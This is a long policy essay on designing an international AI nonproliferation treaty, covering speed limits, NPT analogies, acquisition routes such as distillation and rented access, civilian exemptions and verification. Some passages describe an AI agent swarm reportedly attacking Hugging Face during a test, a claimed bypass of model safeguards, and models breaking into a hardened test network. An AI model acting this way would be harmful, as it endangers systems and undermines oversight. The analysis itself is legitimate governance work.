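A relative limit also has to exempt someone. If every state had to keep its training runs to a tenth the size of the largest run, no state could lawfully carry out the largest run. The NPT exempted the states that had tested a bomb before 1967, but their later bombs did not entitle anyone else to build one. Under a relative AI limit, each advance by the exempt leader would raise the limit for every other state, so the other states would have a reason to want the leader to go faster.

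A common speed limit also binds the leader. Every party reaches new capabilities later, and the ranking stays roughly as it was when they signed.

### A frontier that outsiders cannot see

States can obey a relative limit only if they know what the best models can do, and companies keep much of that secret. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the company thought hard before publishing its internal measurements because they show competitors where it stands. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. If a leader went on training in secret for six months at the usual growth rate of fivefold a year, its largest run would grow by a factor of 5^0.5, or about 2.2. Outsiders who kept to a tenth of the last known run would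 then be using about a twenty-second of the leader's computation.

Governments have badly misjudged a rival's secret progress before. In the late 1950s many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, but by 1961 satellite photographs had shown it had only a handful. *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) argues that Americans who fear China will win if the United States slows down are making the same mistake.

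The American export rule of January 2025 partly avoided this problem by using the best published model, which anyone can test, as its reference point.

### Amodei's scale of agreements

The best-known proposal for a speed limit comes from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that companies admit outside evaluators, that democratic countries agree on safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", and that they then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei had called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would keep going. He says he had changed his mind by September because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors (recursive self-improvement), and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had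 attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test.

Amodei ranks the possible agreements with those governments by difficulty, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

The easiest agreement would ban "certain narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI", such as making biological weapons. A state would give up very little, because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids these weapons and every model would stay lawful.

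A harder agreement would have countries test models for risks such as cyberattacks before release, perhaps through a global standards body. A state would give up some secrecy and some time, but it would give up a model only if a bad test result could block its release. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wanted the American government to have that power domestically. Tests before release would miss any model that a state kept for its own use.

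A "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still. Amodei argues that slowing this improvement from extremely fast to somewhat fast gives up "relatively little strategic advantage" and could make AI much safer. He compares this to Cold War treaties that capped missiles, which limited the possible destruction but left each side its deterrent.

### Whether the missile comparison holds

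The comparison works if both sides slow down together. Suppose that the United States is seven months ahead and that both countries halve their speed. The gap in ability stays the same, and China now needs 14 months to reach the current American level. But if only the United States slows to half speed, its lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after

7 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 14 months

The comparison is weaker on deterrence. A country that can already survive an attack and destroy its attacker gains little from more missiles, so both superpowers could accept a cap. Nobody knows whether AI has a similar level beyond which more capability adds little. If the side with the better model usually wins, for instance by finding flaws in software before the other side repairs them, even a small lead could be decisive.

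Missile caps also shifted competition to what they left unlimited. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their missile launchers but not their warheads, and both then fitted more warheads to each missile. A speed limit that covered only one stage of AI development could similarly shift competition to the other stages.

Altman and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's September essay within hours, but the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic (Berkowitz, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, 2026). Karpf agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the company winning it set the pace (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety before he and Xi talked about guardrails in Shenzhen (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China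 on AI safety*, October 2026).

### How to measure a speed

KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) points out that Amodei's call left open how to measure the pace. One candidate is the share of a company's research that AI does, but that share converts poorly into a speed. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 1 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.33 times as fast. AI presumably also speeds up the work that people still lead, which the share would leave out.

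Inspectors could measure speed more directly by comparing the abilities of a company's best models at two dates. But speed is harder to measure than ability, because it depends on the difference between two uncertain measurements. Suppose each measurement of ability has a typical error equal to one month of progress. Over three months, the error in the speed is √2 ÷ 3, or about 47%, so inspectors could easily mistake normal progress for a serious violation. Over a year, the error falls to about 12%, but by then a state breaking the limit would have had a year's head start.

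Pachocki proposes perplexity as a common measure. It reflects how well a model predicts the next token of unseen text after pre-training but before later training stages. OpenAI tests this on its own unpublished code and reports the logarithm, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5. Models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that models assigned to the correct token rose from about 37% to 47%.

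Perplexity reflects gains from better algorithms, which a FLOP count misses. A commenter quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, prefers perplexity to compute as a measure for this reason. But Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that each company tests on its own code, so nobody can compare the results. A neutral body could fix this by testing every company's models on the same secret text and scoring them per character, because companies divide text into tokens differently.

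Kaplan's other objection, that a limit on perplexity would miss what models gain from later training, is harder to answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same perplexity, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's index of ability and o1 scores 142.5, because o1 gained much more from later training. Kaplan warns that if an agreement limited only perplexity, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Much the same happened after 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to limit missile launchers but not warheads, and put more warheads on each missile.

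### Limits by the calendar

A limit on speed can be written as a rule about dates, so that nobody has to measure speed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Parekh describes it as a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment, with an exception for safety and security work.

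Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate, and optimistically assumes that runaway self-improvement would take six more generations of models. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, while six of 90 days would add almost 18 months. The criticism of the shorter period seems right. But a waiting period has more effect as progress speeds up:

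generations per year = 365 ÷ (days to build a generation + days of waiting)

If a generation takes 180 days, a 90-day wait slows progress by a third at most. If AI cut that time to 14 days, the same wait would reduce the number of generations from 26 a year to between three and four. The real effect would be smaller because companies could still use older models while they waited. The rule also does not limit how much each generation improves. Inspectors would need to be inside the company to see what its staff used the new model for, and safety research is often hard to separate from research that makes models more capable.

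The parties could instead agree on a FLOP ceiling that rises on fixed dates. Finke envisages similar gradual increases, but ties them to conditions. Inspectors could check each step like any other ceiling, but the schedule would have to be surprisingly strict to slow progress much. With algorithms improving tenfold a year, a ceiling that doubled annually would let effective compute grow 20-fold a year instead of 50-fold. On the logarithmic scale researchers normally use for such growth, that is 77% of the old speed, and freezing the ceiling would reduce it to 59%. To halve the speed, the parties would have to lower the ceiling by about 29% every year, unless the ceiling itself slowed the search for better algorithms.

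## Naming the forbidden routes: what "otherwise acquire" would mean for AI

Training limits restrict what a state builds, but a state that trains nothing can still buy, copy or steal a frontier model, or pay to use one hosted abroad. An agreement therefore has to specify which of these routes it prohibits.

### The NPT's verbs

Article II of the NPT forbids states without nuclear weapons to receive, manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear explosive devices, or to seek or receive help in making them. Receiving requires a giver, which may be a company or a state outside the treaty. The ban on help applies before any device exists. "Otherwise acquire" covers any remaining route, such as stealing a warhead or capturing one in war. The phrase appeared earlier in an Irish resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1961. Its catch-all wording helps meet the Assembly's 1965 call for a treaty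 "void of any loop-holes".

A state can also inherit nuclear weapons. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic warheads were in Ukraine, which had not built, bought or stolen them. Ukraine had the warheads on its territory but not the launch codes, which Moscow kept. It joined the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state in 1994, while many of the warheads were still there, and the last ones left for Russia in 1996.

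### Weapons on another state's soil

The same ambiguity affects nuclear sharing, in which a nuclear power keeps weapons on an ally's territory. The United States stations bombs in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. American forces keep custody of them in peacetime, but allied crews train with them and could receive permission to use them in a war. Russia has had a similar arrangement with Belarus since 2023, and President Putin defended it by pointing to the American one.

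Whether this is lawful depends largely on the word "transfer". Many NPT members think moving a bomb into another country counts as a transfer, while NATO governments think the other country must also gain control of it. In 1967 the United States also told the Soviet Union that the treaty "would no longer be controlling" once there was a decision to go to war.

Hood (2025, reissued 2026) rejects the argument that the treaty lapses in wartime in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot*. The text has no exception for war, and its withdrawal clause for extraordinary events suggests that the treaty doesn't lapse by itself. But Hood concludes that neither the wording, the negotiating record nor later practice settles whether stationing, training and joint planning are lawful in peacetime.

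The Americans had deliberately chosen ambiguous words. The Soviet Union knew how the United States interpreted them but never endorsed that interpretation. The United States published its interpretation only eight days after the treaty opened for signature, when 56 states had already signed. A Swedish diplomat confirmed in 1999 that Sweden had signed without knowing of it. Hood thinks opponents of nuclear sharing would now do better to rely on the disarmament pledge in Article VI.

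The negotiators had two clearer wordings available. Britain's delegate said that proliferation occurs when a state "acquires its own independent capability to fire nuclear weapons" without a nuclear power's agreement. A ban based on that definition would prohibit independent control but allow stationing. Latin American states wanted to forbid the "receipt, storage, installation, deployment and any form of possession" of nuclear weapons, which also rules out stationing. They put those words in their own Treaty of Tlatelolco.

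Nuclear sharing involves only a few countries, but companies put AI models on other people's computers every day. An AI treaty that copied the words "transfer" and "control" without defining them would extend the dispute over nuclear sharing to ordinary business.

### Building, buying, copying and stealing

*Training* is the simplest route to classify, because a state that trains a model has manufactured it. In September 2025 two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model. They trained its larger version, which has 70 billion weights, on about 15 trillion tokens. That took roughly 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, six times the ceiling in MIRI's draft.

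*Licensing* weights corresponds to "receive". In January 2026 France's armed forces ministry announced an agreement to run models from the French company Mistral on infrastructure that France controls. Mistral's models trail the American ones, according to *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026), so this would not breach a ban on frontier models. But the example shows why the location of the weights matters more than the contract. A ministry with a working copy on its own machines can keep using it after the licence ends, unless the seller has built in a technical lock.

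*Downloading* fits the verbs less well, since a developer that publishes weights doesn't give them to anyone in particular. In January 2025 India's technology minister said India would soon host DeepSeek's open model on Indian servers. "Otherwise acquire" would cover this unless the treaty exempted published models.

*Theft* is the clearest case of "otherwise acquire". In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI hardware and software. Such secrets could help a state build models but are not model weights, so in NPT terms they are closer to assistance in manufacture.

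A state can lawfully download an older model and produce a prohibited one by *modifying* it. In November 2025 AI Singapore, a national research programme, released a model for Southeast Asian languages that it had built on Alibaba's open Qwen model. That model caused no alarm, but if a treaty required checks only on the starting model, a dangerous model built the same way would escape them.

### Learning from a rival's answers

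Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it gains some of the other's abilities. Developers routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. On 8 September, three American security agencies issued an advisory that named the same three developers, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. Anthropic's September report linked Alibaba alone to more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

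China's commerce ministry called the American claims groundless. It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

There is good evidence that Chinese developers distil American models. Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated methods. It is much less clear how far this explains China's progress. CyberScoop reported that the American agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the firms' strategy. But a count of exchanges doesn't show how much ability passed from one model to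 another, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer.

A developer that distils a rival's model uses the rival's answers to make new weights, without receiving the rival's own. The closest verb is therefore "manufacture", with the answers as the assistance. The rival did not intend to help, but Article II also forbids *seeking* assistance, which would fit. Osmonbekov (2026) says in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that American export controls don't cover distillation.

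A limit on training compute would mostly miss it too. Suppose each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, and a single developer used them all to train a model the size of DeepSeek's V3, which uses 37 billion weights per token:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (16 × 10^6 × 2,000) ≈ 7.1 × 10^21 FLOP

MIRI's draft requires approval only above 10^22 FLOP. On the same assumptions, training on Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would take about 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP, which would need approval but fall under the draft's limit on post-training. The developer would also need chips and a fairly good starting model, so other limits would still slow it down. But a distillation clause would have to restrict what a customer does with a model's answers, as well as the size of the training run.

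Suppliers could also have duties. Article I of the NPT forbids nuclear powers to assist others "in any way", and an AI equivalent might require companies to look for distillation and block it. Anthropic said in October that, in early results, its new safeguards left distillers with 90% to 99% less data, EconoTimes reported. A treaty would also have to hold governments responsible for their companies, because a state's promise not to acquire a model means little if its firms may do so. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the advisory said only that Beijing was likely aware of the campaigns.

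### Renting access

Most governments that use frontier AI don't hold the model weights. They send requests to a company's computers, usually in another country, and receive answers. None of the NPT's verbs covers this, because nobody can buy remote use of a nuclear weapon. The closest parallel is the United States' promise to defend allies such as Japan with its own nuclear weapons. But those allies hope the weapons will never be fired, while a customer may use a rented model thousands of times a day.

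The June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 showed how quickly such access can end. Anthropic received it at 5:21 pm on a Friday, and it covered even foreign nationals on the company's own staff (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026)). The licence requirement covered any "domestic transfer" of the models, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which is how the order applied to people in California. Anthropic had cut off every customer by late that night.

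An official told Axios that another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards. Anthropic replied that it had seen evidence only of a narrow technique used on Fable. It said the technique had found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find.

To get the order lifted at the end of June, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the order (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

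The immediate harm was probably modest, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and Anthropic's other models kept working. But a British member of parliament complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access, and European politicians spoke of a "kill switch", according to Nolan. Many of them called for Europe to build its own models faster. That response is the most worrying result for a nonproliferation agreement, because cutting off states that only rent a model gives them a reason to acquire one.

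### Hosting a locked copy

A company can also put a model inside another country without handing it over. In August 2025 Google announced that customers, including Singapore's government technology agency, could run its Gemini models in their own data centres, even on machines cut off from the internet. If Google keeps the weights encrypted, the host can ask the model questions but can't copy or alter it.

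This arrangement resembles the stationing of American nuclear bombs in Belgium. The object is on the host's soil and the host's staff work with it, but someone else controls it. Under the British definition of proliferation from the 1960s, the host has acquired nothing, while under the Latin American definition it has broken the ban by installing the machines.

In a crisis, the host might similarly be tempted to seize the equipment and try to extract the weights, which it could then copy freely. A treaty that permits hosting would therefore need to set minimum standards for the lock and state that the rules continue to apply in wartime.

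### Forbidding control, possession or use

The drafter has to choose among three bans. A ban on control forbids a state from having a model that it can run or change without the supplier's consent. A ban on possession also forbids having the weights on its territory when someone else controls access to them. A ban on use also forbids renting access to a model.

| How a state gets the model | Closest verb in the NPT | Ban on control | Ban on possession | Ban on use |
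|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, modifying or distilling | Manufacture | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Running a licensed, unlocked copy | Receive | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Downloading or stealing weights | Otherwise acquire | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Hosting a locked copy | Disputed, as in nuclear sharing | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Renting access | None | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |

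The table assumes that each model is powerful enough for the treaty to cover it, and that each wider ban includes the narrower ones. The second assumption depends on careful drafting. A state could keep weights it controls on rented servers abroad, and a possession ban limited to the state's own territory would not cover them.

Under a ban on control, a state gives up its independence in frontier AI but keeps nearly all the daily benefit. It can host a locked copy of a model to keep sensitive data at home, and that copy may continue working if a cable breaks or a foreign company fails. The supplier can still end the arrangement by withholding keys or updates, though perhaps not immediately.

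Under a ban on possession, the state also gives up that protection against a sudden cutoff. Every request goes to a computer in another country, and one letter to the supplier can stop the service the same day. In return, other governments no longer have to trust technical safeguards inside a country that might want to break them.

A ban on use would free the state from depending on a foreign model, but only because the state would have no frontier AI. Its hospitals and companies would have to work with older systems while their competitors did not. The ban would also be the hardest to enforce. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, yet it counted millions of exchanges with Chinese developers who had gone through resellers. In June the company could not sort its users by nationality even under a legal order.

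A ban on control, built on the British test, seems the best of the three. A state would have acquired a model if it could keep running or modifying it after the supplier objected. Engineers could check much of that by examining who holds the keys, whereas lawyers have been arguing over "transfer" since 1968. But the ban would also have to limit when suppliers may cut off access. Otherwise, states would be giving up models of their own for a service that another government could stop at any time.

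## Exempting civilian use when one model serves every purpose

A state that gives up control of frontier models will ask to exempt its hospitals, software firms and universities. Arms negotiators have faced such requests before. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) write in *Dual Use Deception* that every modern arms control agreement limits something that also has a civilian use. They argue that two features of a technology determine how much difficulty this causes, and both make an agreement on AI difficult.

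### Why some dual-use technologies are easier to limit

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian activity. It depends on what the object looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast its owner could convert it from one use to the other. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs.

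The other feature, integration, is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It matters because inspectors of a widely used technology may learn about more than the item they came to check. A rival inspecting a reactor learns little about the host's tanks or aircraft, but a rival inspecting a drone factory might discover weaknesses in many other products.

Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapon technologies. Some changed category over time, which makes 29 cases.

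| Military and civilian versions | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | 2 cases, such as long-range missiles after 1970. States agreed on limits with few obstacles. | 16 cases, such as warships and aircraft. States often agreed on limits, with restricted inspections or none. |
| Hard to tell apart | 6 cases, such as nuclear technology. States agreed on some limits, with a narrow scope or intrusive inspections. | 5 cases, such as cyber weapons and drones. States agreed on almost no limits. |

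Rockets are the most persuasive case, because military and civilian versions became easier to tell apart while the rivals stayed the same. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits.

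During the failed talks on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, the Soviet Union kept asking to include the American Space Shuttle, since a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it.

Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control military AI to face "insurmountable challenges". Inspectors would need access to a system's inner workings to learn what it was for, and that access could reveal secrets about other weapons and products. Five cases are weak evidence for so strong a forecast, and one of them, biotechnology, did produce a treaty, though it has serious verification problems. The study also leaves out components such as microprocessors, so it doesn't test a limit on chips. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful about verification because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can look for without knowing what anyone's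 code is for.

A ban can also apply regardless of purpose, as the NPT's does to peaceful nuclear explosives. A ceiling on training compute applies equally to a cancer model and a cyber weapon, so inspectors don't have to tell them apart. But it also prohibits any cancer model that needs more compute than the ceiling allows, and an exemption for such models would require inspectors to distinguish the two again.

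### How treaties exempt peaceful use

Article IV of the NPT protects nuclear energy based on its purpose, preserving members' right to peaceful use "in conformity with Articles I and II". The article leaves open whether this right covers enrichment, and governments have settled some cases in separate deals. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment in a 2009 agreement with the United States, while the 2015 agreement with Iran allowed it to enrich uranium up to 3.67% and keep up to 300 kg of enriched uranium.

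This vague right has been tolerable because making a bomb from a civilian nuclear program takes several more steps. Even a state that already has enriched uranium must enrich it further, convert it to metal and build a device. A similar right to peaceful AI would protect the same model that other states feared, and its owner could use it for another purpose by typing a different request.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, treats any toxic chemical as a prohibited weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this test the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and law enforcement.

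The criterion covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet, as well as common ones that the treaty doesn't list, such as chlorine. Waterworks everywhere hold chlorine lawfully. Investigators for the UN and the treaty's inspectorate found that Syrian helicopters dropped it on the towns of Talmenes in 2014 and Sarmin in 2015. Using it this way made it a chemical weapon.

Inspectors can check types and quantities instead of relying only on the owner's word. A town that uses two tonnes of chlorine a month can explain a store of five tonnes, but not one of five hundred. Purpose has worked less well as a test on its own. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an opioid gas into a Moscow theatre where militants held hundreds of hostages, and more than 120 hostages died. Russia regarded this as law enforcement. In 2021, nineteen years later, the treaty's members voted, with Russia opposed, that the exemption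 for law enforcement does not cover such aerosols.

MIRI's draft treaty exempts activities, such as training medical models. The developer has to ask first, so nobody needs to reconstruct its intentions afterwards. But the name of an activity is a rough guide to its danger. Evo 2, a model that the Arc Institute in California released in 2025, works only with DNA. It has 40 billion weights and trained on 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code:

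6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

A successor to Evo 2 of the same size would need an exemption. Its medical value would seem to support granting one, since Evo 2 can help predict which mutations in a breast cancer gene are harmful. But later in 2025 scientists used the Evo models to design working viruses. These infect only bacteria, and Arc had kept viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of Evo 2's training data. A technical body would still have to examine much more than the successor's stated medical purpose.

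### The general purpose criterion applied to a model

Suppose a state uses one general model to write software, find security flaws and help biologists. Under a general purpose criterion, the treaty would forbid the weights except for permitted purposes, and the state could truthfully cite all three uses. Chlorine that a waterworks has put into the water supply can't also be put into a shell. But running a model doesn't use up or change its weights, so the state could run the same model for hospitals during the day and against a rival's power grid at night.

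AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) provides the best evidence that one model can serve both civilian and offensive purposes. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the two models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in, which it had spent five months designing, building and securing. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. OpenAI had released the model to the public about two weeks before the institute published its results.

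The institute tested a pre-release version with the cyber safeguards off on an undefended network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The results therefore show what the weights can do rather than what a customer could do with the public version. A state that holds the weights decides whether the safeguards stay on.

Defenders want the same skill. Companies pay security testers to attempt this kind of break-in, and in July AISI's engineers used frontier models to look for configuration errors in their own research platform.

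A treaty could try to copy the convention's test on types by allowing only models whose abilities match their declared purpose. A hospital's records system, for example, does not need to be able to break into networks. But The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute thinks skill at cyberattacks increasingly emerges as a by-product of progress in programming and autonomy. If so, it would be hard to build a model that is excellent at programming but poor at hacking, and the test would forbid either most of what people want from AI or almost nothing.

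The purpose test could instead apply to each request. AI companies already filter requests this way, with mixed success. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes 542 biology prompts that experts sorted into topics to restrict, topics for verified researchers and harmless topics. Over a month in autumn 2026, most models' results were steady, but one of Anthropic's models went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%, which still left more than two in five unanswered.

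Security staff also run into many refusals. In August OpenAI offered vetted defenders a more permissive version of its GPT-5.6 Sol model, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). This exemption depends on who the user is, which makes sense for a company that controls its customers' access. It makes less sense for a state with its own copy of the weights, because the state would be vetting its own hackers.

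### What a matching quantity could mean

The convention's test on quantities looks more promising, but it needs a unit. The number of copies is no use, because copying a model takes almost no effort. A better unit is the computation a state uses to run the model, which inspectors could compare with the work the state declares.

Suppose that a national AI service spends $1 million a day on running a model and can account for all but 1% of it. At the price of the median run in the British test, the unexplained $10,000 would pay for

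$10,000 ÷ $168 ≈ 60 break-ins a day

If the town's waterworks failed to account for 1% of its chlorine, 20 kg would be missing each month. By comparison, German troops released about 150 tonnes at Ypres in 1915, in the first large gas attack of the First World War. The quantity test suits chemical warfare because large attacks take large amounts, but a dangerous use of AI can be too small a share of a civilian service's total use to be noticed.

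The test works better for training, which takes a lot of computation before it produces anything dangerous. If hospitals elsewhere trained X-ray models with 10^21 FLOP, a ministry that asked to use 10^24 would need to explain why. So would a ministry whose training data for an X-ray model included a trillion words of computer code. MIRI's technical body could apply such a test when it decides on exemptions, which would be clearly better than asking only whether the work is medical.

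### Keeping the permitted models narrow

A treaty could also make the permitted models different from the forbidden ones. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests that an agreement might cap code at 5% of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a threshold on tests of AI research. The aim is to prevent models that could automate the research the treaty forbids. Inspectors would identify the training data, sort it into code and other text, and then try hard to bring out the model's abilities, including by fine-tuning it.

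A limit on code set as a percentage of training data can still allow a large amount of it. For DeepSeek's V3, 5% would be 740 billion tokens, whereas OpenAI used about 100 billion tokens of code in 2021 to turn a language model into Codex, one of the first useful AI programming tools. An absolute limit would be stricter. Either limit would also remove one of the most valuable civilian uses of AI, since a model trained on little code writes poor software.

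The limit on test scores is no firmer, because a low score doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, as Scher acknowledges.

There is better evidence on leaving out dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes language models whose developers removed text on dual-use biology before training. The models kept their general abilities, did badly on tests related to biological threats, and resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of fine-tuning. These models had 6.9 billion weights, so the heaviest attack took roughly

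6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP

One H100 running at 40% of full speed could do that in about nine hours. The result is encouraging about attacks by hobbyists, but a government could afford an attack thousands of times larger.

A newer study is less encouraging. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences. The models became worse at predicting features of viral proteins, especially proteins from viruses that infect humans, and stayed about as good on other proteins. The effect was greater in larger models. But fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for about $80 of H100 time, even in the largest models.

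The two studies are compatible because they tested different kinds of model and the $80 attack needs the right data. A state that wanted to undo a filter could probably get that data. Filtering therefore makes an exempted model safer to sell to the public, but it does little to stop the government that holds it.

A narrow model isn't necessarily a safe one, either. According to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, 95% of frontier language models have safeguards, compared with 1.4% of other biological AI models. The boundary between general and narrow models is also fading. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, tested whether models given the start of a little-studied bacterial protein could predict its next building block. Claude Fable 5.2, a general model, beat every open protein model in the comparison. An agreement that restricted specialised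 biology tools would therefore also have to cover some general models.

### Telling running from training

MIRI's draft treaty also relies on distinguishing between running existing models and training new ones. Inspectors can look for signs of training in how chips communicate. In ordinary large-scale training, groups of chips work on different data and exchange their proposed corrections to the weights after every step. For a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, each exchange is about 200 gigabytes, whereas a thousand-word answer to a customer is about 6 kilobytes.

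Slow connections between groups of chips could therefore permit one activity and obstruct the other. At one gigabit per second, an exchange of 200 gigabytes takes about 1,600 seconds, so a training run of 100,000 steps would take

100,000 × 1,600 seconds ≈ 5 years

Customers would hardly notice such a connection. But in 2023 Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method that lets each group work alone for 500 steps between exchanges, with little loss of quality in tests on small models. The run would then need only 200 exchanges, taking less than four days in total. This is a good reason for the draft's restrictions on research into training across many sites.

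Scher suggests that inspectors could also use software to classify what chips are doing from their power draw and memory use. Cloud companies already offer similar tools to detect unauthorised cryptocurrency mining. Scher gives no error rate for distinguishing training a model from running one, and warns that most realistic restrictions on research would be harder to enforce than this distinction. Reinforcement learning makes the two harder to tell apart, since much of it looks like ordinary use.

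Even a perfect classifier would only help enforce limits on training. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the British network without any further training, so a chip monitor would have recorded only ordinary use.

Scher also considers limiting chips to a list of approved models. Altering a file to change its hash would not help an evader, because the altered file would not be on the list. Owners would have to apply for approval again whenever they modified a model, and chips would need a trustworthy way to report which model they were running. The closest precedent, copy protection on films and music, has a poor record.

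An approved list would allow civilians to use the listed models for anything, including attacks. The treaty would then need separate rules on conduct, such as a ban on using AI against hospitals or power grids. Vaynman and Volpe recommend such rules for technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, because states can observe the effects of an attack without inspecting anyone's models. They acknowledge that other states can then respond only after the damage is done.

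## Checking compliance and pricing the exchange when the line is unclear

Rules on conduct take effect only after an attack, so most drafters still want a prohibited object that inspectors can check beforehand. In *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation*, the political scientist James Fearon describes cooperation between states as two successive problems, bargaining over the terms of a deal and then enforcing it. An unclear object makes both harder, because a state can't tell before signing how much it is promising, and inspectors can't tell afterward whether it has kept its promise.

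### Seeing an activity and agreeing on what it is

Inspectors may fail to detect a forbidden training run because it took place in an undeclared building. They may also watch an entire run and still disagree with the host about whether the treaty forbids it, which is a failure of classification rather than detection. Satellites, chip registries and whistleblowers help with detection, but they don't help when the dispute is over a word like "materially", because both governments already have the same facts. The IAEA, for example, learned a good deal about Iran's past weapons studies, but its board never decided whether they broke Article II.

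Even a fairly good test produces many false accusations when violations are rare. Suppose inspectors review 1,000 training runs in a year, of which 10 are forbidden. Their test catches 90% of the forbidden runs and wrongly flags 5% of the lawful ones:

true accusations: 10 × 0.90 = 9

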